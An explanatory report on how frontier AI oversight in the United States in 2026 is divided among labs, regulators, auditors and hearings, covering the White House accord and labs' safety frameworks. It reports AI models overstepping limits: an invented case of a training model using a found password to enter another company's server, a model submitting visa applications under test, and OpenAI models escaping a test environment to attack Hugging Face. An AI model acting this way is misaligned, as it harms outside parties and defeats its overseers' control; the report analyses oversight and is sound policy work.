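# How AI governance is divided among labs, regulators, auditors and public hearings

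## What has to be done to govern AI, and who can do it?

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statutory regulation (laws), co-regulation (arrangements that governments and companies share) and self-regulation (rules that companies write for themselves). For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the laws are few and recent, and much of the oversight still depends on companies' consent.

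Labs, the companies that train frontier models, write their own safety rules. Government institutes test the models, usually because the lab has agreed. Auditors examine a lab when it invites them. Legislators hold hearings that end in recommendations. Hardly any of these parties can order another to act, so it matters who does what and whether some of the work is nobody's responsibility.

The work comes to seven jobs:

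1. Setting a risk limit. Someone has to decide how much danger is too much, for instance that a model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon must not go on sale without certain safeguards.
2. Testing the model, to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how easily a determined user gets past its safeguards.
3. Deciding on release. Someone weighs the test results against the limit and answers yes, no or not yet.
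4. Verifying the lab's claims. If a lab reports that it ran a test, or that it guards its model against theft in a certain way, someone else checks whether this is true.
5. Informing the public about the risks, the tests and the incidents.
6. Hearing those affected, who may care about things that no test measures, such as their jobs or a data centre next door.
7. Imposing a penalty or remedy when a party has broken a rule or done harm: a fine, an order to stop, compensation.

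Some of these tasks have to be done before others. For example, someone has to set a limit before an auditor can check whether a lab stays within it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside checks on labs, and its proposal depends on meaningful standards and strong incentives for labs to meet them.

### Four parties and what each brings

A lab knows its model and controls it, because its staff trained it, hold the test records and can switch it off. They can also deny outsiders access to all of this. But the lab also wants to sell the model before rivals sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early.

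Regulators have public authority, but some public bodies have much more of it than others. A state attorney general can demand documents and sue. A government testing institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute, has specialists and official standing but usually tests by agreement with the lab. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that both institutes found safety problems before release and that the labs then fixed them.

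An external auditor is an outside party that uses non-public information to verify a lab's safety claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator has the narrower task of testing a model's abilities or behaviour. Labs have inside knowledge, but they also have an interest in how their safety claims are judged. Most outsiders are trusted to be impartial but cannot see enough to check those claims. An external auditor is useful because it is independent and can also see inside the lab, though only the lab can grant that access.

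Public hearings draw attention to an issue and give people a chance to be heard. In these open sessions, a legislature or agency questions witnesses or listens to members of the public. A consultation is the written equivalent, a call for comments on a planned policy. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, supports hearings on democratic grounds, arguing that if everyone will feel the effects of AI, everyone should have some part in governing it. The chapter recommends a co-governance model that gives ordinary people part of the decision-making authority and some control over the agenda, neither of which they get by speaking for three minutes at a hearing.

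The table shows which of the four parties could do each of the seven jobs in the United States in December 2026. "Alone" means the party can do the job without anyone else's agreement, "with consent" means it needs the lab's agreement, and "no" means it can't do the job even if the lab agrees. The regulator's column includes the courts through which a regulator acts.

| Job | Lab | Regulator | External auditor | Public hearing |
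|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk limit | Alone, for its own models | Alone where a law gives it the power; otherwise with consent | No | No |
| Testing a model before release | Alone | With consent | With consent | No |
| Deciding on release | Alone | With consent, short of a court order | No | No |
| Verifying the lab's claims | No; it can only check itself | Alone where it can compel records; otherwise with consent | With consent | No |
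| Informing the public | Alone | Alone, except for what it holds in confidence | With consent, for non-public findings | Alone |
| Hearing those affected | Alone | Alone | With consent, if the contract covers it | Alone |
| Imposing a penalty or remedy | No | Alone, where a law applies | No | No |

The lab can do five of the seven jobs, including release, without anyone's permission, while the auditor needs permission for all seven. Auditors currently depend on labs for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. A hearing can ask questions and publicize the answers, but a committee that doubts a lab's test results cannot rerun the test, and only the regulator can penalize a lab.

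### First-, second- and third-party assessment

"Outside" is a slippery word here, and engineers settled on stricter ones long ago. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing under examination:

- In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the thing examines it. A lab that tests its own model is doing this.
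- In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the thing. Buyers belong here, and so do consumer groups and regulators that apply laws for the protection of consumers or the public.
- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

An assessment is first-party when the lab controls the work, even if the lab hires an outside consultancy to do it. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another party's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An auditor could be independent of a lab and still want a favorable result, perhaps because it would bring in the next contract.

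People who write about AI use "third party" more loosely than ISO/IEC does, and tend to apply it to anybody outside the lab. Brundage and colleagues cite the two government institutes' tests as evidence for third-party assessment, although a public body that tests on behalf of the public looks more like a second party in the ISO/IEC sense. The label matters little as long as one asks who controls the assessor and what the assessor wants.

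Testing also differs from auditing. A test measures a characteristic of a model, such as how often it completes a simulated cyberattack. In an audit, the auditor compares their findings with requirements set beforehand. A lab can therefore have excellent test results without having been audited.

### Binding and non-binding

An arrangement is non-binding if it rests on consent and carries no legal penalty for refusing or breaking it. The AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and of UNESCO are non-binding, but Golpayegani and colleagues describe them as political commitments, which governments may find awkward to abandon. They also think the lack of legal duty has limited the practical effect of such documents. They contrast them with the European Union's AI Act, which binds private companies directly.

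The term "binding" applies to individual obligations rather than to whole institutions. In the US Congress, for example, a committee can subpoena a lab's chief executive, who then has a legal duty to attend the hearing, but the report that the committee writes afterwards is only advice.

A lab's voluntary promise can also become a legal duty later. Many labs publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit. For years these frameworks were only promises, but then California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the act's central duty is that a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a developer's failure to comply with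 its own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty, and Steptoe, another law firm, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. The state's Attorney General enforces the act.

A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes this law as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets labs design their own risk practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify what they claim. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

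Still, SB 53 changed the legal status of a lab's safety commitments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation. Whatever a court might decide, the allegation now concerned a possible breach of law, where two years earlier it would have concerned a broken promise. But the lab still writes its own commitments, and the penalties for breaking them give it some reason to make them vaguer.

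Both kinds of obligation arose on 29 September 2026. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that day on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", and the text left room for turning its steps into law later. The same day, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI could choose whether to sign the accord, whereas the subpoena was a legal demand. In mid-November Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without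 adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). With the suit, Bonta is attempting the seventh job, and the court has not yet ruled.

### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost any quality they like in an institution, such as openness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough that an observer could check whether accountability was present. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a specific person or body rather than the world at large. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions before judging the actor's account, and the actor may face consequences.

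An invented case shows how this differs from testing and from disclosure. Three weeks before a launch, a lab's staff test their new model and discover that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a water utility's control software. They add filters, repeat the test, conclude that the risk is now below the company's limit, and launch. The testing gives people inside the lab knowledge of the risk. The lab's disclosure is a paragraph on its website about "elevated cyber capability" and "additional safeguards". Anyone can read it, but nobody has a duty to answer a reader who asks how many attacks still got past the filters.

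Suppose that the lab must also explain the launch to a state agency. The agency's staff request the test records and find that the second round of tests used only English, although the lab promised in its framework to test in several languages. They ask why, judge the answer inadequate, and have the power to seek a penalty in court. This is accountability even if the agency only issues a warning, because for Bovens the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information".

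None of the three guarantees the others. A lab can test its model, find the fault and fix it without disclosing anything. An agency with full legal powers can question a lab and still learn nothing about the problem if the lab's tests were too weak to find it. Accountability also comes late. In the invented case, the agency reached its view after customers already had the model. Bovens does acknowledge that actors who expect a bad verdict often change course beforehand, and most of the benefit probably comes from this.

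Consultation is not accountability by the same definition, because nobody has to justify past conduct and no judgement follows. It does give people a say before a decision, which may add to an arrangement's legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to accept it.

How much accountability exists in AI governance depends heavily on what counts as a consequence. Bovens deliberately defines the term broadly. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often get results without any power to punish, and he counts bad publicity, or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, as a consequence. By this definition, hard questioning by a Senate committee is a consequence for the head of a lab. The obligation to give an account can even be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Someone who counts only fines or court orders will find much less accountability.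 *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later paper, divides accountability into three steps (explanation, debate, consequences), which helps to show how far a given arrangement goes; a lab's published safety report, for example, usually stops at explanation.

The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. In Bovens's example, audit offices expose waste that they cannot correct, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Divided oversight of AI could work the same way, with a watchdog noticing a missing document and an attorney general going to court over it. But the division also creates what Bovens, writing about large public organisations, calls the problem of many hands. When many people have contributed to a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for it. If a lab tested a model, a government institute tested it again and an auditor approved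 the lab's procedures, each of them can blame the other two when something goes wrong.

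## What did the White House accord of 2026 assign to each party?

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is the clearest current example of companies and a government dividing AI governance by agreement. The commitments fill one page and the signatures another.

Reports disagree about the accord's name. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that Trump posted the text on Truth Social as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", so that title is safer to use. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that on the day of the signing Trump also ordered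 federal agencies to adopt the term. The accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies train and sell now, although its title suggests machines far beyond human ability.

### Who signed

Four chief executives signed the accord: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI. Some later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI because, as Rugaber and colleagues explain, xAI is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia differs from the other companies because its main business is selling the chips they use to train their models.

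The list does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any company based outside the United States. Because the agreement is voluntary, it places no obligation on companies that stay out of it. If outside audits turn out to be slow or embarrassing, the six companies on the list will be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't join.

### The four layers

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino describes them as follows:

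1. Internal controls. The company monitors a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. The risks to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, a clause that followed several incidents of this kind at the signatories.
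2. An internal team. It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it makes sure that problems get fixed.

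An invented case shows how the layers should work together. A model in training finds a stored password and uses it to log in to another company's server. The alarm on outgoing traffic doesn't go off because an engineer had disabled it on those machines after repeated false alerts. A month later, the internal team reviews the alarm settings and discovers the gap. The external auditor then stages a break-out to test the repaired alarm. The board committee reads both reports and asks the head of research why one engineer could disable an alarm alone. Every layer after the alarm has done its job, but the server's owner may still not know about the intrusion, because all the reports go to people inside the lab.

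The external auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls operate as the company intended, so a lab that designed a weak alarm and kept it switched on would pass. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" makes the task less clear, because an evaluator might test how well a model can hack, which would not establish that the lab's controls work.

### The three lines model

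Large companies have managed risk in a similar way for years. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, calls its version the three lines model. The first line is the managers and staff who make the product and deal with its risks from day to day. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance officers, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two, stays independent of management and reports to the board. External auditors are outside the three lines.

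Most of the accord fits this model. The staff who run the controls belong to the first line, and both schemes have a board at the top and an auditor outside. The internal team is harder to place. It looks like internal audit, because the board committee is to hear from "internal auditors". But when the White House set deadlines in December, it described a team that would monitor model safety, which is a risk department's job.

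A lab could probably set up either a risk team or an internal audit team and claim to have complied. The choice matters because the two answer to different people. A risk officer usually reports to management and may have helped design the monitoring that failed. An internal auditor can take a bad finding to the board even if the chief executive objects. If one team does both jobs, it audits its own monitoring.

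The board committee's independence also depends on who chooses the directors. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. He could in principle replace directors who pressed him too hard, and the accord does not change that.

### The task force

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

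Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Scott Kupor; and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition. Ferguson was appointed even though Trump had seemed to leave the FTC out. When asked on 29 September who would deal with harmful uses of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he omitted the FTC.

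The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends around 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

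*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and that Michael is to build a system for labs to report incidents. The system is meant to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). This would fill a gap in the accord, whose four layers carry information only as far as a company's board.

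The task force first acted before the system was in place, after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Its four leaders told companies to report and correct rogue behaviour immediately, and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. Gold, in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. It is unclear how much power the warning carries, since it came with no new rules. A lab that ignored it would risk angering the country's intelligence chief and the head of the FTC, which may well be enough to make most companies report incidents. But companies still don't know exactly what they must report or what happens if they don't.

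Clayton may also allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). One example in American finance is FINRA, an industry body that writes rules for brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body with similar powers would be much stronger than the accord, but one that companies could leave at will would add little.

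### The deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists each company's commitments.

By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

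By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The dates make the promises easier to check, but their order is strange. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor could use. The commitments set no date for an auditor to finish, so the board committee may well hold its first meeting without an audit report. Companies only have to "aim" to hold that meeting. The task force's period ends about two weeks after the January deadline, so the companies will have chosen their minimum standards before the government has worked out its own part.

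### What the accord leaves unassigned

The next table applies the seven jobs from the previous section to the accord and its December deadlines.

| Job | Who does it under the accord | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk limit | Each company | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and regular meetings among the six on best practice |
| Testing a model before release | Each company | A shared commitment to monitor capabilities and alignment |
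| Deciding on release | Unassigned, so still the company | Nothing |
| Verifying the lab's claims | Internal team, external auditor and board committee, for the controls only | Most of the accord |
| Informing the public | Each company, for its roadmap only | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 |
| Hearing those affected | Unassigned | Nothing |
| Imposing a penalty or remedy | Unassigned, except that the board committee sees to internal fixes | Nothing |

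The accord is mostly about verification, which was among the weaker parts of the existing arrangement. Six competitors promised an outside check, which is a real gain. The accord doesn't change who decides on a release. A board committee that received an alarming report could presumably press management to delay a launch, but none of the four layers requires the committee to do so or makes a launch conditional on a clean audit.

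The companies have promised to publish very little. Each has to announce its roadmap, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that each must publish a process for the controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. These documents describe plans, and test results and audit findings could stay private. The public may instead get assurances like the one that came out of the December meeting. After reports of an AI breakthrough that might threaten encryption, the task force and the six companies jointly stated that recent advances pose no immediate, widespread threat to it. That may be right, but the task force was reassuring the public alongside the companies it oversees.

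The accord also does not define an adequate audit, so each company can still settle the terms with its auditor, including how serious a failing must be before it goes in the report. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules on this, partly in the profession's own interest, because without them auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who do less.

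Members of the public have no part in any of the four layers. At the same White House meeting, executives responded to one source of public anger, the data centres being built near people's homes. Trump said that companies would give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. Residents might welcome both, but the offer came from a meeting between the president and the companies, and people who object to the data centres themselves had no say in it.

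The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A lab's promises could still gain some legal force indirectly if the lab makes them specific and public. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that broke their published privacy promises. A lab that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face a similar case. A lab that copied an accord commitment into its safety framework would also have to honour it under California's SB 53.

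### The argument over self-policing

Trump defended self-policing partly by telling reporters that frontier models are very complex and that outsiders would find it hard to "get into" them. He also thought the companies had good reason to be careful. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and that they would be "policing each other". On the same day, he promised never to stifle the technology's growth and said there would be no second place in the race with China.

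A House task force had earlier proposed principles and legislation for AI, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had since made them obsolete and that agreement in Congress was hard to reach.

The company heads mostly presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said its purpose was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), and he called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Huang denied that safety and innovation conflict. Amodei was more guarded. On the day he signed the accord, he said that the risks were "very real" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion.

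Critics mainly object that the companies still choose how much oversight they get. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that they can still define its scope and scale. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much when nobody has made sure that the labs' intentions match the public interest. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead, because developers are racing each other while the American people bear the costs. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can work, but only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

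The complexity Trump cites is a good reason for a lab's own staff to run most of the tests, but a much weaker reason to let the lab keep the results to itself. His argument also fits badly with the accord, whose main innovation is to bring in an outside auditor.

It matters much more whether fear of ruin keeps companies careful. Fear can do this only if customers, investors or rivals find out when a company has been careless, but the accord sends the evidence to the company's own board. The six companies can't do much to police each other either, since none of the layers lets one inspect another. Pascal's point about costs also applies. In the invented case above, the intrusion harmed the server's owner, who may never have been the lab's customer and so would have no business to take elsewhere. Self-policing is more plausible for faults that annoy paying users than for dangers to everybody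 else.

Johnson is probably right that detailed technical rules would age badly. A list of required tests written in 2024 would look dated by now. But a duty to publish audit findings, or a penalty for labs that break their own safety standards, could work for several generations of models without amendment.

The accord is a modest improvement on the realistic alternative, which was state law plus whatever each lab had promised on its own. Critics tend to compare the accord with federal regulation, but that autumn the president opposed it and Congress was at an impasse. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them, but the accord applies the same commitments to all six, and they now have dates. A director who has received an auditor's written warning would also find it harder to plead ignorance in court. In the new year,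 outsiders will be able to see whether each company has announced its roadmap. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditors are any good, since a company has promised to hire one and can keep the findings private.

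## What do labs decide for themselves, and do they keep their promises?

The White House accord left each company to set its own risk limits and to decide alone whether to release a model. A lab explains how it does both in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their frameworks without needing outside permission.

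### From a risk to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it separates the stages clearly. OpenAI announced a rewrite of it in August 2026, but its biological limits appear in almost the same wording in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

OpenAI chooses which risks to track, and its three categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, which includes the use of models to sway voters, because it did not fit the criteria. The risk is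 back in the governance framework as "harmful manipulation" because the European code of practice covers it. The governance framework also sets a far lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because every new model would look like a small step if OpenAI compared it with last year's chatbots. A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development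 until it had worked out what they should be.

OpenAI staff run automated tests to check whether a model may have crossed a threshold, using cutoff scores fixed in advance. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what it could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower work, such as laboratory studies with human participants or a review by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

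If it has, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose a safeguard against each and measure how well the safeguards work. To stop a would-be poisoner, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, monitor conversations for signs of weapons work, or restrict the model to customers it trusts. The advisory group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

The advisory group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it. A biologist who thinks the filters are too weak could persuade the whole group and still be overruled by the chief executive. Only the board ranks above the chief executive. It can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

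### Three frameworks on biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover the same danger, with different people in charge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for help with known weapons | Significant help to people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale (2025 wording) |
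| Limit for new weapons | The model can replace one of the few specialists whom a well-funded team would need | The model helps an expert create a new threat, or does all the work itself | No separate limit in the 2025 version |
| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body, which reviews a safety case |
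| Who changes the framework | The chief executive and the officer propose; the board approves after consulting a trust | The legal department runs the process for the governance framework; a board committee oversees material changes | The company, which has issued four versions |

According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot broadly deploy a model until its governance body has approved a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

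The labs' limits for known weapons are similar. All of them depend on words like "significant" and "meaningful", and each lab's own staff decide what those words mean for a given model. The labs differ more in what they promise to do about new weapons. OpenAI promised to stop development until it had a standard for safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and to extend them to the most likely routes to such a weapon. It also recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, under which even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model, but it declines to commit to that standard alone.

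Google DeepMind's latest version, by contrast, became stricter on two points. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, describes new "tracked" levels that prompt an assessment before a model reaches the critical level. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic put five versions into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which redefined its threshold for new biological weapons. An outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic kept a promise therefore has to check which version was in force at the time. Frequent revision is defensible in a field that moves this fast, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, while OpenAI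 allows itself up to 30 days after a material change to publish its updated governance framework.

OpenAI designates its governance framework under California's law, and says the document is meant to meet baseline legal requirements. It keeps a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that go further. Anthropic also handles additional legal duties in separate documents. The more ambitious promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce in court.

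### Scores for earlier promises

Labs made broad promises before most of them had frameworks. In July 2023, seven companies agreed with the Biden White House on eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

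In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that guards its weights well but says nothing publicly about it would also get a zero, so the study probably understates what the companies did. But outsiders have little use for a commitment if they can't tell whether the company has kept it. A high score does not rule out security incidents either, since models from the lab that scored highest in 2025 broke into another company's systems in 2026.

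At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the model-evaluation research group METR, 12 of the 20 had published a policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR also found that the policies had much in common, including conditions for halting development.

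The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might exceed human abilities. The institute wants much tighter limits on AI, and the grades partly reflect what its panel thinks a responsible company should do, so they are a weaker guide to promise-keeping than Wang and colleagues' scores, which measure companies against their own promises. Both sets of scores show a wide gap between the best and worst companies.

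### Late reports and looser rules

Some lapses are small. Anthropic (2026) reports in a log of changes to its policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, which is plausible. It also responded by extending the interval to six months. It had a reason, since rushing makes tests worse, but it was also loosening a deadline it had missed.

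Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the model card, which summarises safety tests, about three weeks later. Anyone deciding whether to use the model in those three weeks had to do so without the test results. Google described the first release as experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

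Anthropic narrowed a security rule in May 2025. It had committed to protect models of a certain capability against theft by a broad range of attackers, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was a trick that would let many users bypass the safeguards. The argument may be right, but the company made the change eight days before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4, and readers could reasonably wonder whether it had changed the rule to fit what it could do.

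The largest retreat came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version replaced that commitment with regular risk reports, promises that depend on what competitors do, and public goals that Anthropic does not treat as "hard commitments".

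In exchange, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. It now reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must also get an outside review when a report both covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Outsiders may learn more about a dangerous model than before, but they have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop building it.

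### When a lab paid for caution

The best evidence that frameworks can restrain a lab comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2026. That summer, some of its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The company also had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be Critical for cyberattacks.

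In August OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, a serious burden for a company that is always short of computing power.

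On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical and that its release required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite only after it suspected that Astra already had. It paused and worked out stronger safeguards, roughly as it had promised. But it was choosing the standard for Critical models while one was waiting for release, a pressure that setting the limit in advance should prevent.

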